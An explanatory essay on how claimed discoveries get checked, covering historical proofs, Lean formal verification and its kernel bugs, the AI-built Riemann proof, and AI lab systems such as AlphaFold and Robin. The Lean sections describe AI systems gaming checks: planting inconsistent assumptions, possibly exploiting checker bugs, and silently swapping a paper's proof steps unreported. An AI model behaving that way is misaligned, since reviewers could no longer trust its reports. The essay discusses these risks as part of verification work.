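According to the four-colour theorem, any flat map can be coloured with at most four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois gave a proof that needed more than a thousand hours of computing.

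They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They then listed more than 1,800 arrangements of countries and argued that this map must contain at least one. For each arrangement, they used a computer to show that any map containing it could be reduced to a smaller map, and that any four-colouring of the smaller map would yield a four-colouring of the larger one. Every map smaller than the smallest one that needs five colours can be coloured with four, so that map can be too, which is a contradiction.

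Many mathematicians distrusted the computer's part of the proof because nobody could check it by hand, but the significant error that came to light was in the part done by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, found it while checking about 40 per cent of the argument that the list was complete, and reported it in his 1981 master's thesis. Appel and Haken corrected it. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues found the original proof so hard to verify that they produced their own, with 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier formalized a version of their proof in 2005.

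The Robbins problem was the first well-known open question that a general theorem prover answered. It concerns Boolean algebra, the rules for combining statements with "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether all of these rules follow from three. Two say that the order and grouping of statements joined by "or" make no difference. The third says that

not(not(x or y) or not(x or not y)) = x.

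Ordinary logic obeys this equation. The open question was whether every system that obeys the three rules must be a Boolean algebra. Steve Winker had shown that deriving a certain weaker condition would be enough to prove this. In October 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, derived that condition after about eight days of searching. The proof was short enough for people to check by hand, and a second program verified it too, so it did not matter that the search was opaque.

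Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was much harder to check. The conjecture, made in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74 per cent of space, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. In 1998 Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of about 250 pages that depended on roughly three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but could not check all the calculations and had no energy left to continue.

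The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway. By then Hales had started a project to formalize it, which finished in 2014. The team found errors in the original text, but none were fatal. Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) puts the work at about 20 person-years and 500,000 lines. Few authors would spend that long removing the last one per cent of doubt about their own theorem. The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days suggests that the work no longer has to take so long.

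### Errors in the longest human proof

Easier formalization also lets mathematicians check proofs they accepted long ago. The largest is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Every finite group can be broken down into simple groups, roughly as every whole number can be broken down into primes, and the theorem lists all the finite simple groups. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about a hundred mathematicians.

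Daniel Gorenstein declared the classification of finite simple groups complete in 1983, but the proof had a gap that wasn't filled until 2004, in 1,221 pages. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) describes a group of specialists who were then part way through rewriting the whole proof.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a full Lean version, which dozens of AI agents had written in 24 days, directed by its staff. Most of the problems the agents exposed were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) also counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, about one for every 440 pages.

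The most serious flaw was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which helps to show that nothing is missing from the list. According to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), John Walter's proof relied on a claim that a certain collection of groups is closed, meaning that a particular operation never leads outside it. The agents found a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), which has 58,800 elements. Axiom's team then worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new result that fills the gap. Cook (2026) stresses in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem and the classification are both correct, and that only the published argument was flawed.

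Axiom sells mathematical AI, so it had a reason to make the errors sound important. But the counterexample is a specific group that any specialist can examine, and the company has published its Lean code. Experts had been right about the theorem for forty years but had not noticed that one of its supporting proofs was wrong.

### Programs credited with discoveries

Reviewers can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, but when the claim is that a machine made a discovery, they also have to check how the discovery was made.

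Douglas Lenat built AM, short for Automated Mathematician, as his doctoral project at Stanford in the 1970s. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and judging which were interesting. Lenat reported that it arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and that it conjectured that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way. Mathematicians already knew all of this, so the program was interesting for how it got there.

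In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared the thesis's general claims with its detailed description of the program and found discrepancies. The thesis presented a simple, uniform mechanism driven by the rules of thumb, but some of the work seemed to happen elsewhere in the program, and some rules looked too specialized to count as general methods of discovery. They concluded that other researchers could not build on AM because nobody could tell what had produced its results.

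Lenat and John Seely Brown replied in the same journal with *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. They defended the program but changed the explanation of its success. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by altering these programs. For example, one program tested whether two lists were equal by comparing their first items and then the remaining ones. When the comparison of items was removed, the program tested only whether the lists had the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small changes often produced something meaningful, so much of AM's apparent creativity came from Lenat's choice of language. As the concepts became more complicated and their programs longer, random changes mostly produced nonsense, and AM stopped making discoveries.

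EURISKO, its successor, could also modify its own rules of thumb. It designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the wargame *Traveller* in 1981. Lenat sifted its results between runs, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program about 40 per cent.

BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed from the late 1970s, looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, it tried their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. A planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the time it takes to complete an orbit, P, show how this works, with the Earth's values set to 1:

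| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. The ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states. Critics pointed out that BACON's builders had already done the hard part by giving it the two relevant quantities and no irrelevant ones. King claims only that BACON showed a machine can carry out one part of discovery in a restricted setting.

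Adam, the yeast robot, was different because it was meant to find answers that weren't already known. King and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes produce 13 enzymes, and confirmed 12. They repeated some of the work by hand, using different methods, and the results agreed. They also searched the literature and found strong existing evidence for six of the 12, which Adam's incomplete database had lacked. Adam therefore discovered less than the first count suggests, but the claim is easier to believe because the team ran both checks and published the unfavourable result. The physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams replied that such machines could at best fill in details within an existing theory.

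### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson became famous when it beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, on a product that recommended treatments, and sold it to hospitals in several countries.

The main published evidence for Watson was how often it agreed with doctors. In one study of 638 breast cancer cases at an Indian hospital, its recommendations matched those of a panel of specialists 93 per cent of the time. But agreement does not show that patients do better. A system that copied the panel perfectly would score 100 per cent without improving anyone's treatment, and where the two disagreed, either recommendation could be wrong. No trial showed that patients lived longer because their doctors had used Watson.

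In 2017 and 2018, the health news site STAT reported that IBM's Watson for Oncology was trained largely on invented cases written by a few doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, with only 106 cases for ovarian cancer. Internal IBM documents listed "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, including one to give a drug that can cause serious bleeding to a patient who was already bleeding severely. The hospital said that this recommendation was part of a test and did not involve a real patient. IBM later dropped the product and sold most of its health data business in 2022.

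### How the errors came to light

| Claim | Who found the problem | Time until found | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's four-colour proof, 1879 | Another mathematician | 11 years | Proof failed, but the theorem is true |
| Appel and Haken's proof, 1976 | A master's student | About 5 years | Authors repaired it |
| Lenat's account of AM, 1976 | Two outside researchers | About 8 years | Lenat revised the explanation |
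| Walter's group theory proof, 1986 | AI agents and Axiom's staff | 40 years | New proof |
| Wiles's first proof, 1993 | A referee | About 2 months | Wiles and Taylor repaired it |
| Watson for Oncology, 2010s | IBM's own staff, then journalists | Several years | IBM withdrew it |

In the fastest check, a referee had the whole argument, a duty to follow every step, and an author who answered questions. Walter's proof was also public, but once specialists had accepted it, few had a reason to go through it again. People have more reason to check a proof of a famous result, so an AI company's proof of an obscure one may get less scrutiny.

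Everybody who made these claims stood to gain from them. Wiles kept quiet for months about the gap in his proof, and IBM was selling Watson. Self-interest did little lasting damage in mathematics because outsiders could eventually read the whole proof. Hospitals that bought Watson could not inspect its training cases, and the agreement studies could not reveal errors it shared with the doctors who trained it. A blind test against patient outcomes could have revealed them, much as the CASP contests test predictions of protein shapes against unpublished structures.

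All the flawed proofs in the table were of true theorems, but this is weak evidence that experts' confidence in a result is worth more than the details of its proof. These are famous cases, and theorems become famous partly because they hold up. Nobody could have repaired the proof that Gallardo and Cowen withdrew for the invariant subspace problem, because the statement they were trying to prove was false.

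## How can one tell that a computer-checked proof proves what is claimed?

Many of the 2026 results came with Lean code, and the Riemann proof was at first only Lean code. Lean is much stricter than a referee, but it checks only that a piece of code proves a particular formal statement. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about, and that no bug in Lean let a bad proof through.

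### How Lean works

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement followed by a proof. Every expression in Lean has a type; for example, the type of 5 is "natural number". A statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is also a type, and the expressions of that type are its proofs. Proving a theorem therefore means writing an expression whose type is the theorem's statement.

For example, suppose p is a proof of A, and f is a proof that A implies B. In Lean, f is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so f(p) is a proof of B. If p were a proof of something else, Lean would report an error. Checking a long proof takes an enormous number of such steps, but none of them requires judgement.

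Writing out every step of a proof by hand would be very tedious, so people and AI systems write short commands, such as one to simplify an equation. Lean expands these into the full proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks. If a command produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it, so most of Lean can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

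Most projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that experts review. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. A new proof can use any of these theorems without proving it again. The definitions need more careful human review, because no program can check whether the code for "simple group" matches what mathematicians mean by the term.

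Proofs in Lean normally rely on at most three standard axioms beyond its basic logic. But users can add their own axioms, including the theorem they want to prove, and can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Anyone can detect both by having Lean list every axiom a theorem depends on.

### Does the formal statement match the informal one?

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove exactly that formal statement? Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

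Buzzard illustrates the first question with two lines of Lean, one to load Mathlib and one to define "FermatsLastTheorem" as the statement

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still accepts the definition, because it checks only that the statement is well formed, not that it is true. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

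Someone would soon have noticed Buzzard's mistake, since nobody could have proved the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If somebody tried to repair the definition but typed a < 0 instead of a > 0, the statement would cover no cases, because no natural number is less than 0. It would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it, still under the name "FermatsLastTheorem".

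An expert can spot either mistake in a single line, but checking is harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code before any proof begins. The statement of Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 crucial lines, which include definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to no infinite family. Mathlib still lacks most of these groups. Buzzard wrote in November that he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

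He considered the proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list of finite simple groups, the theorem would be false and the agents could not have proved it. But this argument does not rule out a definition that was too broad, which would make the list longer and the theorem easier to prove, so people still need to read the 5,600 lines.

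Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one the paper claims. About 290 of the results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published the collection before finishing some of the formalizations. The company had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so readers who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "verified" would be the ones making the error.

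### Does the code compile and prove that statement?

Compiling a Lean project means running Lean on every file to check for errors. This used to be trivial, but AI systems now write projects too large for an ordinary computer to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, in case it tried to delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for anything until he saw the code compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), he reports that the 13.4 million lines took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

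Code can compile without proving the intended theorem, for example because it redefines a familiar term or adds an axiom. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) warned that an AI could make a proof look believable simply by placing inconsistent assumptions before the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem would be technically correct but worthless. Rute added that such tricks had been rare so far.

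A program called Comparator guards against them. Someone other than the proof's author writes the theorem statement in a separate file, called the challenge. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which can no longer run commands. Outside the sandbox, the kernel checks the exported proof, and Comparator confirms that the theorem matches the one in the challenge and uses only permitted axioms. The Lean manual recommends this for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large rewards. Buzzard ran it on the Fermat proof, which passed.

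Without such a check, a tick on the screen is weak evidence. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a bogus proof with ticks beside it. Trail of Bits, the security company that published it, had found a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

### Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

A bug in the kernel is more serious, because everything else depends on it. In July 2026 one such bug let through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, halving the number if it is even and tripling it and adding one if it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. Both Lean and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it.

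Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from False, so the bug made everything provable. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, explains the error, which concerned types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles these by building a helper type. If the original type had a parameter that played no part in its data, that parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. An author could hide an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check that place, but it had an unrelated bug. The disproof exploited both bugs by hiding an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that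 Lean never checked. The nanoda bug had been fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, but the disproof had passed an older version of nanoda.

Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he did not know of a single case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it breaks down too. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. That is a good answer to Paulson, although people had gone looking for these errors. A second checker is useful only if its mistakes differ from the kernel's, and a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it had copied that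 part of the design.

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker that came with a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote one, called con-leche, under his close supervision. The reliability proof matches every type with a set and every expression of that type with a member of the set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of False. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this rules out programming mistakes in the checker, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent.

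This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is reliable. But a kernel bug could undermine con-leche only if it had also let through a mistake in that proof. Faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program are a more practical worry. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same method. The same fault is unlikely to affect both versions. Since October, Lean has included both checkers, along with nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all.

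Some people feared that an AI agent told to prove a hard theorem might look for a bug in the proof checker instead, if that was easier. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had explicitly asked it to. That is reassuring about the proofs released so far, but few people would have noticed an attempt buried in millions of lines of code, so it is still worth running several checkers.

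### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof he had developed with Claude as 17 million lines of Lean with no comments. He did not publish a draft in ordinary language, which had passed 250,000 pages. There was no paper to referee, so Buzzard's questions were the only way to judge the claim.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at every negative even number, and the hypothesis is that all the remaining zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the year before, so Alpöge could not have chosen the definition to suit his proof.

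Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line: any complex number s at which zeta is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the conditions by removing them one at a time. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because −2 is a zero whose real part is not 1/2.

The condition that s is not 1 was missing from David Loeffler's first version of the hypothesis, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and as a result Mathlib's zeta function has a value of about −0.977 at 1. If that value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since it isn't 0, the condition makes no difference.

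Alpöge's release also contains statements about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta. Fewer people had read these statements because they were new. They cover less than some mathematicians mean by the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which can include much broader families. Even so, all the statements in the release fit into about twenty lines, while the definitions for the finite simple groups take 5,600.

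Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the code on the day of the release and listed the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the theorems use only the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, so nobody had altered its definitions. But the files had compiled in Lean 4.33.1, which had the bug that Trail of Bits reported, so successful compilation was not enough by itself.

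Volunteers wrote a challenge file containing the statements and importing only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate tool built into con-leche both confirmed that the proof's theorems matched it. Several checkers then went through the proof:

| Checker | Relation to Lean's official kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | The official kernel, run again separately | Accepted all 175,187 files |
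| nanoda | Written independently, in Rust | Accepted the full proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Follows the official design closely | Accepted all files, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | Has its own proof of reliability | Accepted the full proof in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust version of con-leche | Accepted the full proof |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron included with Lean at first gave no verdict because they could not handle one of the definitions, but a newer version of con-leche could. Claude also wrote con-leche, so an Anthropic model may have been helping to check its own work. That concern does not apply to nanoda, whose author is a person, Chris Bailey, or to Lean's official kernel, which is older than any of these models.

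On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct, with "full confidence". It lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. But Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the kernel's check of the export was still unfinished the next morning, as was the last stage of the Comparator run, which Buzzard was waiting for. The certificate therefore seems to have been slightly premature in listing the official kernel. This matters little, because the kernel had already accepted every compiled file and the other checkers had accepted the export.

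The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician can confirm the proof "with full certainty". Taken literally, this is true of any long proof, including those people have read. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after Vakil posted it, readers using AI models reported problems with it, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Alpöge's proof is much harder to understand than Masullo's, but the evidence that it is correct is far better.

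On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than one two-hundredth of the original length, and Sutherland checked that too. The shorter proof uses a different version of Mathlib, in which some underlying definitions have changed. Sutherland noted that nobody had formally checked that the statements in the two proofs are equivalent.

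### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

Another problem is that a paper and its accompanying Lean code may contain different proofs. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, although the written one was still wrong.

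This happens because an AI system that formalizes a proof usually keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean does not compare the code with the paper. If a written step is wrong or awkward to formalize, the system can replace it with another, and nothing in the process requires it to report the change.

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function and its first m derivatives, using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it is a weaker lemma. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/|k|³. The number of grid points at distance about r from the centre grows in proportion to r, so their terms add up to about r × 1/r³ = 1/r², and the sum over all distances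 is finite. The Lean proof uses terms that shrink like 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative.

The second mismatch is in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure. The Lean version has a different bound, which includes an extra quantity, and reaches it by a different method. Neither version follows easily from the other.

The theorem that Lean checked is still proved. The Lean proof relies on the lemmas as the code states them, and those were strong enough to reach the conclusion, so the theorem would be true even if the paper's version of a lemma turned out to be false. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper contains an error. They argue that the Lean check can't establish that the paper is correct, so the paper needs referees like any other.

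A mathematician who wants to use the paper's methods and needs the lemma with m + 4 derivatives cannot cite the Lean proof for it, because Lean has checked only the version with m + 5.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that removing every ambiguity from mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem, so none can translate every possible text faithfully. But a reader usually wants to compare just one paper with one piece of code. The group's work on Navier–Stokes shows that this is possible, though slow.

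This problem did not arise for the Riemann proof because it had no paper. Alpöge plans to write one, and the existing checks will cover its arguments only if somebody confirms that they match the code.

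## How are claims checked when the judge is an experiment?

A computer can check a formal proof using only the proof itself. A claim that a powder is a new compound or that a pill helps scarred lungs also requires measurements, because checking the calculations cannot show whether the powder is that compound or whether the patients would have improved without the pill. The measurements can also be wrong.

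Scientists guard against this in several ways. In a blind prediction, people commit to an answer before they can see the result. A control shows what happens without the treatment. Scientists also replicate the work, ideally in a laboratory with different equipment. A clinical trial randomly assigns patients to a treatment or a comparison group. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who received which.

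### AlphaFold and the CASP contests

The clearest blind test is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest biologists have run every two years since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it can do. Finding the order of the amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape can take years.

The organizers look for laboratories that have worked out a protein's shape, or soon will, and have not yet published it. They give the contestants only the order of the amino acids and collect predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes, with each team identified only by a number. No contestant can have trained on the answers. All the teams work from the same list, so no team can report only its successes.

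For the main score, the assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one. They calculate the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their measured positions, then within 2, 4 and 8, and average the four percentages. An ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom. If the percentages were 70, 90, 98 and 100, for example, the score would be 89.5. The wide limits give some credit for a rough likeness, and the narrow ones separate good predictions from excellent ones.

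In 2016, the best teams typically scored about 40 on the hardest proteins. DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold raised this to just under 60 in 2018. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall. Experts informally regarded a score of 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement, because two measurements of the same protein also differ slightly. AlphaFold 2's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with almost 3 for the next best team.

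One of the targets came from Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen whose group had tried for about ten years to work out a protein's shape from its X-ray data. They solved it in half an hour using AlphaFold's prediction as a guide. In another case AlphaFold scored badly, but a later reanalysis suggested that errors in the laboratory's structure partly explained the low score.

John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that the problem was in some sense solved. He was right about the problem CASP had mostly set, predicting the shape of a single protein chain from its sequence. But "protein folding" also refers to how a chain finds its shape so quickly, which AlphaFold does not explain. Many proteins also change shape as they work, or have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 compared each protein with related proteins in other species, so it tended to do worse when few of these were known.

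According to King, a public database now holds more than 200 million predicted structures, and AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Nobody has measured most of the structures in the database. Biologists can still use them sensibly because AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and they can check those scores against structures that laboratories have measured.

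### The A-Lab and GNoME

In November 2023 Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, had attempted 58 new inorganic compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. The targets were crystals that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Another program then used these measurements to identify each product. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system tried a different recipe.

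There was little doubt that the robots could mix and heat powders, but within days the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London questioned whether the program had identified the products correctly. He then went through all of them with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues. Their reanalysis, published in 2024, concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

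One of their objections was that the program fitted the X-ray data badly. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks, and identifying the crystal means finding a structure that would produce the same pattern. Several fits were too poor to support the identifications.

The other main objection concerned disorder. In an ordered crystal, two metals might alternate like the black and white squares of a chessboard. If the metals are arranged at random instead, most of the peaks stay in the same places, but the extra peaks caused by the alternation disappear. The calculations had predicted ordered crystals, and the program accepted products that matched the main peaks. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues argued that many of the products were disordered versions of those crystals, which chemists already knew.

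Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, conceded that a person could have analysed the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robotics, but the paper had also claimed new compounds, and that claim depended on the X-ray analysis. Unlike a CASP contestant, the A-Lab also used its own software to determine whether it had succeeded.

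Later surveys describe the A-Lab more cautiously. King lists its contribution as autonomous synthesis and does not mention new materials. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate how much a claim of success depends on reliably identifying what was made. The same objection came up in 2025, after a laboratory made a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that Microsoft researchers had designed with a model called MatterGen. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the compound was a disordered one known since 1972 and that the model's training data had included it.

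A related dispute concerned GNoME, a DeepMind system described in *Nature* alongside the A-Lab. It predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which DeepMind listed about 380,000 as the most stable. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known compounds with the same ingredients would have lower energy. The calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. It does not establish that anyone can make the crystal or that it would be useful.

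Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Thousands of the entries contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which rules out most practical uses. They suggested calling the entries compounds and keeping the word "materials" for substances with some demonstrated use.

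DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. These matches show that GNoME can predict real crystals. But they are only about 0.2 per cent of the list, and chemists chose to make them for their own reasons, so they are a poor guide to the rest. A fairer test would be to draw a few hundred entries at random, try to make them, and have outside crystallographers identify the products.

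AlphaFold, GNoME and the A-Lab's software are all narrow AI.

### Robin and the retina

Robin is a biological research system from FutureHouse, a laboratory in San Francisco. It runs on two general-purpose language models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia (2026). In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments.

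Given the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and suggested ten possible causes to investigate. Its top-ranked idea was to help certain cells at the back of the eye swallow waste. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs that might do this, and another language model ranked them in a tournament. The researchers tested the top five. One of them, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more waste, as an earlier paper had found. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on, and then proposed a second batch of drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

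Human researchers soaked retinal cells in the drug for an hour, added tiny beads that light up once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. As a control, other cells received only the liquid that carried the drug. Robin had recommended using real fragments of light-sensing cells, which these retinal cells have to clear away in the eye, but the researchers used beads because they were available.

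Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Analysing this kind of data requires deciding which signals come from healthy single cells and which from debris, clumps or dead cells, and different choices can change the average. Both analyses found an increase, but their disagreement makes its size very uncertain. The paper's main text gives the human figure only in brackets.

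The preprint's abstract says that Robin identified "a novel treatment". The experiment supports a much weaker claim, that ripasudil makes retinal cells in a dish swallow more beads. To be a treatment, ripasudil would also have to make cells clear more waste inside the eye, the extra clearance would have to slow the disease, and patients would have to keep more of their sight without serious side effects. The preprint reports no tests of any of this in animals or patients. Ripasudil's record as an eye drug makes a trial easier to start, but is weak evidence that the trial would succeed.

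*Nature* published a revised paper on Robin in May 2026, on the same day as a paper on Google's AI co-scientist. In an update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report that the new version includes tests in cells taken directly from human retinas, which are a better model of the eye than a cell line grown in laboratories for decades. Robin also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that alters the cells' daily rhythm and has never been given to people. These are among the strongest laboratory results from general-purpose AI in 2026, but Nature Asia notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

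### How far AI-designed drugs have got

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small group, Phase II looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase III tests whether the drug works in a larger group. The best-documented AI-designed drug is rentosertib, which began Phase III in 2026.

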